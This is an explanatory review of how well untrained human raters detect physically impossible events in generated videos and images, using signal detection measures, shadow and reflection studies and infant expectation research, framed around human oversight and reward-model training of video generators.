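# Can ordinary raters spot physically impossible events, and what this means for oversight

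## What raters are asked to judge and why impossible events make a useful test

Video generation models are AI systems that make short videos from text, a still image, or both. The videos can be sharp and well lit and still show impossible events, such as a cup hanging in the air, milk losing volume as it is poured into a glass, or a shadow falling towards the lamp. Companies and researchers ask people to judge the videos, both to measure how often this happens and to train models to do it less. Many of these people are ordinary raters, meaning that they have no special training in physics or video analysis. They judge physical plausibility, which is how much an event looks like it could happen. An event is a violation if the laws of physics rule it out in the situation shown, even if nobody notices.

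### The rating task

The simplest task is to give a yes or no answer about one clip. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) showed 16 untrained viewers silent clips of four to eight seconds, half of them real and half generated, and asked whether each looked physically realistic. The viewers had to answer yes unless they saw a clear glitch, so doubtful clips were counted as realistic, which favours the model.

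A yes-or-no judgment also puts a slightly bent trajectory in the same class as a ball that flies upwards. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) preserved the difference by having 459 annotators score clips from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible). They gave each clip a separate score for every physical law that applied to it, usually two to four from a list of thirteen. This was because a pouring scene can show convincing flow while some of the liquid disappears, and a single score for "fluids" would average the two. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) asked raters for one score from 1 to 5 for the whole clip and added a checklist of concrete rules, such as that the ball should go down. Raters marked each rule as followed, violated, or impossible to determine from the footage.

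In the third format, the rater sees two clips and picks one. For *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026), 21 volunteers watched pairs side by side and chose the clip that looked more physically plausible. The annotators for *WorldJen* (2026) could not abstain, but they could say whether their choice was slightly, clearly or much better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found comparisons easier to collect than absolute scores in some domains and just as useful for learning what people prefer.

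Pairwise comparison has a serious weakness for finding violations, because one clip still wins when both are impossible. Bansal and colleagues chose scores over rankings partly because a preference gives the order of two videos but not how far apart they are. Some researchers collect both kinds of answer. In the study for *SIFT* (2026), 20 participants scored videos from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs.

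### What happens to the answers

One use of raters' judgments is to rank models. Arena (2026) is a public website where visitors vote on the output of anonymous models. Its text-to-video table of 12 May 2026 ranked 39 models using 420,893 votes. Such tables use Elo points, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one beats the other. The leading model had 1457 points, the runner-up 1435 and the last-placed model 1007. On the usual Elo formula, the leader would win about 53 per cent of contests against the runner-up and about 93 per cent against the last-placed model.

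These contests measure which clip people prefer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's rankings for one week in November, notes that the votes reflect users' subjective preference and do not measure absolute ability. A visitor who votes for the prettier clip is following the site's rules, and the table doesn't show how many winning clips contained a physically impossible event.

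The other use is training, and it usually runs through a reward model: a model that learns to predict human ratings and then supplies the score that another system trains to maximise. Christiano and colleagues worked out an influential version on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a description of the task one or two sentences long, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds over each pair. The researchers fitted a reward r to these choices, on the assumption that

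P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. Two clips with equal reward split the raters evenly, and a lead of one unit for A means that about 73 per cent of choices should go to it. The agent then trained against r, with people commenting on less than one per cent of what it did.

The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This accounts for carelessness but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from a preference in the reward model's training data.

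*Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adjust video models after their initial training, gives the same preference formula as the standard way to train a reward model. Its examples include Seedance 1.0, which the Chinese company ByteDance trained on several rewards at once, for following the prompt, plausible motion and visual fidelity. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the generator directly from the pairs, so raters' choices set the training target in both methods.

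### Oversight by someone who cannot check the answer

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues called the person comparing clips in the 2017 experiments a "human overseer". Oversight works as long as that person can tell good output from bad.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of keeping oversight working as AI systems improve, but researchers define it in two somewhat different ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on how to make a limited amount of human attention go far enough. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervisors' ability, because the system may be better than they are at most of the skills the task requires. More attention helps with the first problem but may not help at all when supervisors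 lack the skill.

The ability problem is the harder one. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) applies the same requirement to training, where feedback must be accurate even though the task is too complex for people to verify directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a circular "dependency trap", in which people most want help from AI where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to get, but need human judgement to be confident that the help is good.

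A rater watching a generated clip is in a similar position, on a smaller scale. Nobody can weigh the ball or run the scene again, so the rater must judge from the clip alone.

### Impossible, unlikely, synthetic, ugly

Counting a rater's mistakes requires a clear question, but four questions are easy to confuse: whether the event is impossible, whether it is merely unlikely, whether the footage is synthetic, and whether it looks good.

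Raters are asked to judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, whereas deepfake detection aims to find out whether footage is synthetic. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real recording of melting ice played backwards. The clip shows a puddle in a warm room turning into a solid block, so a deepfake detector should pass it and a physics rater should flag it. They also had to remove reversed clips from the library of real videos they used to build their test. A generated clip of a ball rolling off a table and falling as a real ball would is synthetic but physically sound. A rater who flags it because it "looks like AI" is judging whether the clip is synthetic instead of whether the event is possible.

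Distinguishing impossible events from unlikely ones takes more care. A coin that lands on its edge and stays there is rare, but it breaks no physical law. The ice is a subtler case, because the equations that govern single molecules work equally well forward and backward in time. The second law of thermodynamics, which is statistical, rules out the refreezing. So few arrangements of the molecules lead back to the block that physicists treat the event as impossible. The surroundings also matter, since the same puddle would turn to ice in a freezer, though as a flat sheet.

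Rating scales can blur the distinction between unlikely and impossible events. The 1 to 5 scale in *VideoPhy-2* is labelled from "very unlikely" to "very likely", but it defines 1 as numerous violations of physical law and 5 as none. A rater who follows the labels will give the coin on its edge a low score, while one who follows the definitions will give it a 5.

The most persistent source of confusion is a video's visual quality, which raters can mistake for its physical plausibility, and sometimes the instructions cause the confusion. *VideoPhy* (2024), the predecessor of that test, told raters to count a grainy or speckled still scene as poor physics. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* told its volunteers nearly the opposite, to attend to motion and visual defects and ignore sharpness. Telling people to ignore visual quality may not be enough. *PHYPROBE* (2026) points out that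 physical errors and visual defects often appear in the same clip, and raters then respond to the overall impression.

Asking raters about physical plausibility and visual quality separately helps somewhat. In the study for *Proprio* (2026), volunteers answered both questions while comparing clips from a new method with clips from a baseline. When both clips started from the same image, the new method won 67.9 per cent of the comparisons on physics, while most volunteers had no preference on visual quality. So people can judge the two separately, at least when the clips look much alike. When the clips started from text alone, the scenes differed more and the new method won on both physics (66.3 per cent) and visual quality (55.3 per cent), so it is harder to tell how much one answer influenced the other.

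| Clip | Impossible as shown? | Merely unlikely? | Synthetic? | Looks good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage of melting ice, reversed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Flawless generated clip of a ball falling off a table | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real footage of a coin landing on its edge | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grainy real footage of a falling ball | No | No | No | No |

### Where the right answer comes from

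Testing a rater requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer established without relying on that rater. There are three main ways to get it.

A simulator computes motion from equations, so an experimenter can use one to make a clip with a single error of known size, such as a ball that falls under four fifths of normal gravity. No other method gives such fine control. Simulators are much less useful for judging a clip that a video model has already produced. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a child kicking a ball against a wall. A faithful simulation needs the position and shape of the foot at impact, the dynamics of the kick, the air pressure in the ball, and the ball's material. Those values don't exist for a generated clip, because it doesn't record a real event.

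Comparing a generated video with a matched real recording removes the need for equations. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark made up of films of real physical experiments. A model receives the opening of a film and continues it, and software compares the result with what actually happened. Lin and colleagues object to this method because a recording shows that one outcome is possible without ruling out others. For example, a ball rolling across a table may stop halfway or go over the edge. To address this, they wrote the expected outcome into the prompt, specifying that the ball "reaches the edge, falls off".

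Recordings used as an answer key also need checking. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and refined 57.6 per cent of its samples. When they ranked six video models on the old and new versions, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's τ of 0.46 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Roughly one in four pairs of models swapped order.

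Some studies show raters a reference video. The 34 evaluators for *PhysInOne* (2026) watched one before they ranked generated versions of the same scene. This probably improves their rankings, but it also lets them spot differences from the reference, so the result is weak evidence of what they would notice without it.

The third way is to take a physically possible scene and break it on purpose, by deleting an object in mid-flight or reversing the film, so that the person who edits it knows what is wrong and when. These clips can be mixed in with ordinary items as seeded faults, without telling the raters, and the share that raters catch directly measures their performance. This does not show whether the errors that video models make on their own are of the same kind or equally easy to see. Editing can also leave a blurred patch or a jump that gives the clip away to people who never noticed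 the physics. Reversing the film leaves no such trace, which is much of the reason to use the melting ice example.

Zhang and colleagues used real recordings for the physically possible half of their test and generated clips in which they had already found clear glitches for the other half. This is a fair way to find out whether untrained viewers see what careful viewers see. The untrained viewers often did, though they also passed many faulty clips. But the method is poorly suited to finding errors that nearly everyone misses, because a violation that the screeners overlooked is never labeled as one.

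### Why physics

Raters have a lifetime of experience with physical events. The crowd workers for *VideoPhy* didn't need to be taught that water flows down from a tap or that a log keeps its shape while it floats. Even five-month-old infants look longer when the liquid in a glass tumbles out as a solid. If a layperson accepts a faulty proof in cryptography, the reason is that they don't know the subject. It is harder to explain why they would accept a clip of an impossible fall, and the mistake is more informative, because they have the relevant experience.

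Impossible events also make a useful test because the experimenter can know the right answer. Someone who has reversed a film of melting ice can count both the violations that raters miss and the physically possible clips that they wrongly reject. In much of the work that worries researchers on scalable oversight, the rater lacks the experience to judge and nobody else knows the right answer, so mistakes go uncounted.

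## How to score a rater, worked through on a study of impossible shadows

A useful score has to measure separately how well a rater distinguishes violations from sound items and how readily the rater flags items. Counting mistakes is not enough, because a rater who flags every clip misses no violations and one who flags none never rejects a sound clip, even though neither can tell the two apart. A study of shadows makes a good worked example because simple geometry determines which of its pictures are impossible.

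### A shadow that can be proved wrong

In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers computer-generated city scenes with a single distant light as the sun. Light travels in straight lines, so the tip of a lamppost's shadow, the tip of the lamppost and the sun all lie on one line. An undistorted photograph keeps straight lines straight. Anyone with a ruler can draw a line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object, repeat this for other objects, and see where the lines cross. That point is the sun's position in the plane of the picture, often beyond its edge. If one shadow's line misses it, no single sun could have cast all the shadows. The test works outdoors in daylight but often fails indoors, because a room may have several lamps.

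To make impossible scenes, the researchers rendered each scene again with the light moved 800 metres to the left or right. They cut one lamppost's shadow out of the new version and pasted it over the original shadow, so that it was inconsistent with every other shadow in the picture.

In Experiment 1, 102 people each viewed four scenes and judged whether the lamppost's shadow was consistent with the other shadows. Two scenes were intact and two were altered, but people didn't know the proportion. The researchers made the task easier by telling people to assume a single light source, showing them the lamppost alone for four seconds before revealing the rest of the scene, and setting no time limit. People correctly judged about 75 per cent of the consistent scenes and 46 per cent of the inconsistent ones, an average of 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

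### From two percentages to four measures

The thing to be found here is a violation, so the hit rate H is the share of inconsistent scenes that people flagged:

H = violations flagged / all violations = 0.46

The false alarm rate F is the share of consistent scenes that they wrongly flagged. They accepted 75 per cent of those, so

F = sound items flagged / all sound items = 0.25

A hit rate of 46 per cent looks worse than a coin toss, but a coin would also have flagged half of the sound scenes. Youden's J takes this into account by subtracting one rate from the other:

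J = H − F = 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21

J is 0 for a rater who cannot discriminate and 1 for a perfect one. It needs no theory and is easy to explain, but it still depends on how cautious the rater is. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, is meant to remove that dependence. It assumes that each item gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies from item to item, forming two overlapping bell curves, one for sound items and one with a higher average for violations. The rater flags an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

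Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the peaks. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Excel calculates it with the function NORMSINV. For the shadow study, z(0.46) is −0.10 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives

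d′ = −0.10 + 0.67 = 0.57

c = −½ (−0.10 − 0.67) = 0.39

The two curves are little more than half a standard deviation apart, so they overlap heavily. The positive c means that people leaned towards accepting the shadows, which is why they caught fewer than half of the violations. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 61 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged about 39 per cent of the sound scenes. Their overall accuracy would hardly have changed, because it was low due to poor sensitivity.

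Stanislaw and Todorov warn that subtracting false alarms from hits does not fully separate sensitivity from bias. For example, a much stricter rater with the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.57) but a c of 1.5 would flag 11 per cent of violations and 4 per cent of sound items, for a J of only 0.08.

The distinction matters when someone tries to improve a check. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their threshold changes. Remedies developed for that problem would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. In video rating, *Physion-Eval*'s instruction to call a clip realistic unless it contains a clear glitch would probably raise c, as would similar instructions. Rewriting the instruction might produce more hits and more false alarms without making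 anyone better at seeing violations.

### Why the published averages are lower

Nightingale and colleagues scored each person separately and then averaged the scores. They report an average d′ of 0.41 and an average c of 0.29. Pooling everyone's answers gives higher figures of 0.57 and 0.39.

Scoring people separately is awkward when each one judges only two scenes with violations and two without. A person's hit rate can only be 0, ½ or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and at 1. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of items flagged and 1 to the number shown. Someone who flags neither violation gets a rate of 0.5/3, or 0.17, and someone who flags both gets 2.5/3, or 0.83. Even someone who judges all four scenes correctly then has a d′ of 1.93.

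With that correction, the percentages from Experiment 1 give an average d′ of 0.41 and an average c of 0.28, which match the published figures almost exactly. With two items of each kind, the corrected average d′ is always 1.93 times J, so in this design it adds no information beyond J.

The correction matters much less when each rater sees more items. In an example from Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, with 47 hits out of 60 and 21 false alarms out of 60, it changes d′ only from 1.17 to 1.15. The main alternative corrects only rates of exactly 0 or 1. To support correcting every rate, Landy cites Hautus (1995), which compared how much each method biases d′.

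Pooling can mislead too, because it makes equally able raters look less sensitive than they are if they set their thresholds in different places. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore recommend pooling only for people with similar sensitivity and bias. The pooled d′ of 0.57 and the average of 0.41 come from the same answers, so comparing one study's pooled d′ with another's average would be a mistake.

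Readers also need to check where a paper measures c from. Landy measures it from the peak of the curve for sound items, which gives 0.385 in the worked case. The formula above measures it from the midpoint, which gives the same rater a c of −0.20, a bias towards flagging.

### The same ability in pairs and on a five-point scale

Suppose a rater compares two clips, one sound and one containing a violation, and picks the one with less evidence against it. The difference between the two amounts of evidence is d′ on average. Because both amounts vary, the standard deviation of the difference is √2, not 1. The chance of a correct choice is therefore

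P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.57/1.41) = Φ(0.41) ≈ 0.66

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. Raters who miss more than half of the violations when they see items singly would thus choose the sound item in about 66 per cent of pairs. The result sounds better, but it comes from the same ability. The impossible item would still win a third of the time.

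This is a prediction, since Nightingale and colleagues did not run the shadow test in pairs. It assumes bell curves of equal width and raters who don't favour one side of the screen, though Landy notes that people in such experiments often do.

The same analysis works for scores from 1 to 5. An analyst first counts only a score of 1 as a flag, then a score of 1 or 2, and so on, which gives four pairs of hit and false alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false alarm rates gives a curve, and the area under it equals the share of correct choices the rater would make if shown items in pairs. Analysts can use this area to compare studies that used different formats. They can also tell from the curve's shape whether the two bell curves are equally wide, which they can't tell from a single pair of rates.

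### When violations are rare

Half of the scenes in the experiment were impossible. A company checking the output of a good video model may face a much lower proportion. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are faulty and that raters perform as they did on the shadows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Sound | 238 | 712 | 950 |
| All items | 261 | 739 | 1,000 |

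The raters catch 23 faults and let 27 through. Of the 261 items they flag, only 23 are faulty, or about 9 per cent. An expert who rechecked every flag would go through 11 items for each real fault. When p is the share of items that are faulty, the general formula is

share of flagged items that are faulty = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

At the experiment's own proportion of one half, the same formula gives 65 per cent. The raters are no worse when the proportion is lower, but they have many more sound items to misjudge.

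Approval is also weaker evidence that an item is sound than it seems. Before the check, 5 per cent of the items were faulty, and 3.7 per cent of the approved items still are. Someone who saw only that over 96 per cent of the approved items were sound might credit the raters, but the figure is high mostly because the video model made few faulty items to begin with.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading. It rises from 61 per cent in the experiment to about 74 per cent here, though the raters have not changed. A rater who passed everything without looking would be right 95 per cent of the time.

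The best threshold depends on how common violations are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Landy's rule for an ideal observer, rewritten so that c counts from the midpoint, is

best c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

If 5 per cent of items are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best c is about 5. In practice, a rater with that c would flag nothing, because the rater's evidence is too weak to outweigh the 19 to 1 odds that an item is sound. If a miss is instead 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is zero. The experiment's c of 0.39 would suit a job in which a miss is about 15 times as bad.

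People do not set their thresholds this precisely. Landy reports that they usually move their thresholds in the right direction when proportions or payoffs change, but not far enough. Rarity may also change how carefully people look, which is a separate problem.

### How wrong the picture has to be

The other six experiments in the 2019 study varied the task and the size of the error. In Experiment 2a, 109 people rotated the lamppost's shadow until it looked right. Only 7 per cent of the shadows were within one degree of the correct position, 51 per cent were within ten degrees and 95 per cent were within forty. In Experiment 2b, another 102 people could also change the shadow's size. They did about as well, with 46 per cent of shadows within ten degrees.

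A rotated shadow has the wrong shape for its new direction, which might have given people an extra clue. Experiment 3 instead used the shadows a lamppost would cast if the light were somewhere else. 114 people scrolled through 11 versions of each scene to find the consistent one. They chose it 25 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. They chose it or one of its immediate neighbours 55 per cent of the time, even though the light moved 200 metres between neighbouring versions. So people know roughly where a shadow should fall, but accept a wide range around it.

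The last three experiments used reflections in the front of a building, which obey a similar rule. The lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel, and in a picture they converge on a single point, as railway tracks do. The researchers replaced the reflection of a street sign with one from a sign standing further forward or back, so that its line no longer passed through that point. The angles below are the average size of this error. J and the pooled values of d′ and c come from the reported percentages, and the last column gives the researchers' own averages.

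| Experiment | People | H | F | J | Pooled d′ | Pooled c | Published d′ and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: shadows | 102 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.41 and 0.29 |
| 4: reflections, 1° error | 79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.01 and −0.15 |
| 5: reflections, 3.5° error | 97 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.26 | −0.05 | 0.91 and −0.03 |
| 6: reflections, 2.4° error | 120 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.46 and 0.12 |

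In Experiment 4, people flagged 58 per cent of the impossible reflections, but they also flagged 58 per cent of the possible ones, so their answers gave no indication of which reflections were wrong. Hit rates alone would still make people look better at judging these reflections than the shadows in Experiment 1, where the hit rate was 46 per cent.

Between Experiments 4 and 5, the researchers moved the sign's reflection further and changed the viewpoint so that the lines converged nearer to the middle of the picture. Experiment 6 kept the new viewpoint but went back to the smaller displacement, and J fell by half. In the combined data from all three experiments, people gave more correct answers on the inconsistent scenes when the angle of error was larger. A convergence point nearer to the centre did not help, though it should have if people had been working out where the lines met, so they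 were probably judging whether the reflection looked about right.

An earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo (2010), described by Nightingale and colleagues, also fits the idea of a threshold. Viewers judged simple geometrical objects with shadows and reflections. They identified nearly all of the impossible scenes when the shadows ran in opposite directions, but did little better than chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room, even though both kinds of scene break the same law. A claim that people can or cannot see impossible shadows therefore means little without the size of the error, and the same is true of errors in motion.

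More time did not obviously help. Across the seven experiments, people spent an average of 17 to 57 seconds on a picture, far longer than the three to five seconds that contractors spent on a pair of clips in Christiano and colleagues' work. Confidence did not predict accuracy on the shadows, and it was associated with slightly better detection of bad reflections in only two of the three experiments.

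There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly young, and each gave only four answers. The 46 per cent figure comes from 204 judgements, so sampling error alone could move it by about seven points either way. The pictures were stills of artificial city scenes. The researchers also told people where to look, so a rater who has to search a whole clip would probably catch fewer errors of the same size.

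### Flagging a picture without finding the fault

A hit normally counts as a success even when the rater flagged the item for the wrong reason. An earlier study of doctored photographs, *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017), shows how often that can happen. Its 707 participants each saw ten photographs, half of them altered. Some changes were physically possible, such as whiter teeth or an added boat, while others were impossible, such as a face with its shadow on the wrong side.

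People correctly classified 66 per cent of the photographs. They recognised 60 per cent of the altered ones and accepted 72 per cent of the originals. The researchers report an average d′ of 0.80 and a c of 0.16. Anyone who said a photograph was altered then had to point to the change on a grid of nine squares. Overall, people located 45 per cent of the alterations, compared with the 24 per cent expected from random clicking.

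In a second experiment, 659 people saw new photographs and had to point to a square whether or not they had noticed anything. They flagged 65 per cent of the altered photographs, but in 18 per cent of cases they flagged the photograph and then pointed to the wrong place. More than a quarter of the apparent hits therefore came with a wrong location, and some of the correct locations must have been lucky guesses. In 10 per cent of cases, people called an altered photograph genuine but then pointed to the altered part.

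Asking for a location may change how people judge. In the second experiment the leaning towards acceptance disappeared (c was −0.07), and people wrongly doubted 42 per cent of the originals, up from 28 per cent. The researchers suggest that the extra question made people look more carefully, noting that the average time per photograph rose by 14 seconds. But the median time fell from 30 seconds to 24, so a few very slow people may explain the rise in the average. The two experiments also used different photographs, so the cause of the change is hard to identify.

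The researchers had expected physically impossible changes to be easier to detect. This was true in the first experiment but not in the second, where people did better with added or removed objects than with wrong shadows or distorted geometry. In the second experiment, people were more likely to detect alterations that changed the picture's colours and brightness more (a correlation of 0.80 across the 30 altered photographs). They seem to have noticed that something looked off without working out that it was impossible.

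An older result also shows why hit rates should be reported with false-alarm rates. *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (2015) cites a test in which people judged 64.7 per cent of images correctly but identified only 38.3 per cent of the fakes. If half of the images were fake, people accepted about 91 per cent of the genuine ones, which would give a pooled d′ of about 1.05 and a c of 0.82. On that assumption, they were more sensitive than the people in the shadow experiment, but caught a smaller share of the fakes because they were much more reluctant to flag images.

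### Impossible shadows in generated pictures

AI image generators have made the kind of errors that the line test exposes. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) examined pictures from DALL·E 2, an early generator from OpenAI. The shadows in these pictures usually agreed with their immediate surroundings but not across the whole picture, and the reflections were often implausible. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained programs to look only at geometry, including the relation between objects and their shadows. The programs reliably separated generated pictures from real ones. These findings show that a picture can contain measurable errors and still look convincing. Because the generators are now old, the findings don't show how common such errors are today.

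Recognising AI-generated pictures, like recognising deepfakes, is a different task from noticing broken physics. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. The paper lists violations of physics as only one of five kinds of clue, with others including odd anatomy and plastic-looking textures.

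How well people recognise generated pictures also varies a great deal with the pictures and the people. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) did only slightly better than chance on portraits. The young adults in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) correctly identified 84.7 per cent of generated portraits and 85.7 per cent of real ones, a pooled d′ of about 2.1. Neither result can be used as an estimate of the hit rate on impossible shadows.

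A fair test of shadows also has to remove clues unrelated to light. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) reports such a test on vision-language models, AI systems that answer questions about images. When the researchers made bad shadows by rotating good ones, the models scored 64.0 per cent. Some rotated shadows were partly out of view, and some showed traces of editing. After people screened out the flawed examples, accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent. On the main test, which avoids these clues by design, the models scored 51.4 per cent, close to guessing.

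The same concern applies to Experiment 1 of the 2019 study, where only the inconsistent scenes contained a pasted shadow. If the pasting left visible traces, some people may have flagged scenes because of them, and the true hit rate for impossible light would be below 46 per cent. Experiment 3 avoided the problem by rendering every shadow directly, and people were still imprecise.

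## Violations people notice readily: objects that vanish, float or pass through others

People judge shadows poorly even when they know which shadow to check, but they do much better with violations of a few basic rules about solid objects. *Permanence* means an object continues to exist when nobody can see it, and *solidity* means two solid objects cannot occupy the same space. *Continuity* means an object moves along an unbroken path, and *support* means an object with nothing beneath it falls. Much of the evidence that people hold these expectations comes from babies, who can't say what they think of an event but look longer at some events than at others.

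### The violation-of-expectation method

Researchers first show an infant one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. They then show two new events, one physically possible and one impossible, that otherwise look as alike as they can make them. An observer times how long the infant looks at each. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the researchers infer that it violated an expectation.

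Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) tested 21 infants in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The trials were repeated until the infant's looking time had fallen by at least half, which took about seven trials. The researchers then put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees, and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees as though the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box still in place. The researchers used a one-way mirror to switch unnoticed to an identical stage with no box in the way.

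The infants saw the two events alternately, usually three times each. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The observers watched the infant through peepholes and could not see the stage, so they did not know which event was showing.

The infants looked longer at the impossible full swing (p = 0.0004), even though they had just grown bored with that movement. A preference for new movements would have made them look longer at the shorter, possible swing. For another 22 infants, the box stood beside the screen, so both swings were possible, and these infants had no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that the hidden box is still there and expect it to stop the screen. The psychologist Jean Piaget had put this understanding at about nine months, when infants begin to search for hidden toys.

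### Surprise or familiarity

The main objection is that infants may respond to how new or familiar an event is, without knowing that it is impossible. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants*, expressed this as a small model. After habituation to the full swing with no box, the predicted looking times are

impossible event: L − S + B + P

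possible event: L + S + B − P

where L is the general level of looking, S is the effect of a change in the swing, B is the effect of a change in whether the box is there, and P is the effect of impossibility. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a difference of 2P − 2S. Infants will look longer at the impossible event if P is positive, which is the original explanation. But they will also do so if P is zero and S is negative, meaning that they prefer the swing they already know. Infants sometimes do prefer familiar events, particularly when they have not finished taking them in.

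To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events and then tested every infant on four events. Familiarity and novelty, not impossibility, accounted for the looking times. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seen it seven times.

In the 1985 control group, the box was out of the way, so P drops out of the difference and only −2S is left. Infants who liked the familiar swing should therefore have preferred it there too. Some did, but only on the first pair of trials and only if they saw the full swing first. In the main experiment, the preference lasted through all three pairs, whichever event came first. Familiarity therefore probably explains some of the 1985 result but not all. Still, the later experiments found no effect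 of impossibility, so the drawbridge is weak evidence on its own.

Psychologists still disagree about the violation-of-expectation method. Paulus (2022) argued that it depends on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) replied that it is an important tool and measures what researchers use it to measure. *The violation-of-expectation paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reviews the criticisms and rebuttals. Baillargeon ran the drawbridge study, and she and her colleagues warn readers against being sceptical of the method from the outset.

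OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience programme at Johns Hopkins University, describes a more direct test that combined many infant studies from about 20 years. Infants' age best predicted how long they looked at unexpected events, while how quickly they had become bored earlier on best predicted how long they looked at visually new events. If infants looked at impossible events only because they were new, the same factors should have predicted both.

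Not all measures give the same result. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil size instead of looking time and found expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. The evidence that infants respond to more than novelty is therefore stronger than the evidence that they understand object permanence at five months. Raters are adults, however, and adults do call these events surprising.

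### What happens in an adult's brain

Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, showed 49 adults in an MRI scanner animations modelled on infant studies. In some, an object passed through another, hovered without support, or vanished and reappeared. In others, a character behaved oddly, for example by taking a needless detour. Participants only had to pay attention and respond to occasional checks unrelated to physics.

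The left supramarginal gyrus, a brain area active when people predict how objects will move, responded more to physical violations than to matched possible events, but did not respond more to odd behaviour. Areas involved in deliberate attention responded more to both kinds of surprise. Early visual areas responded equally to expected and unexpected events, so the stronger responses elsewhere were not just reactions to how the violations looked. The researchers found this pattern in 17 people, registered their predictions, and found it again in 32 others.

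The response faded quickly. When the researchers analysed the whole brain across all of the first experiment, they found no consistent effect. Their main results come from the first eight minutes of that experiment and the first 14 minutes of the second. Rating sessions can easily last longer, but nobody in the scanner had to report violations, so it is unclear whether raters' reports would fade too.

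Electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) show the timing in more detail. Balaban, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory*, showed 16 people three-second animations in which one or two objects crossed a stage and passed behind a screen. Sometimes two objects went behind the screen and only one came out, or one went in and two came out. Participants had to remember the objects' shapes and colours while the researchers measured a signal that grows with the number of objects held in memory and dips briefly when a person loses track of one.

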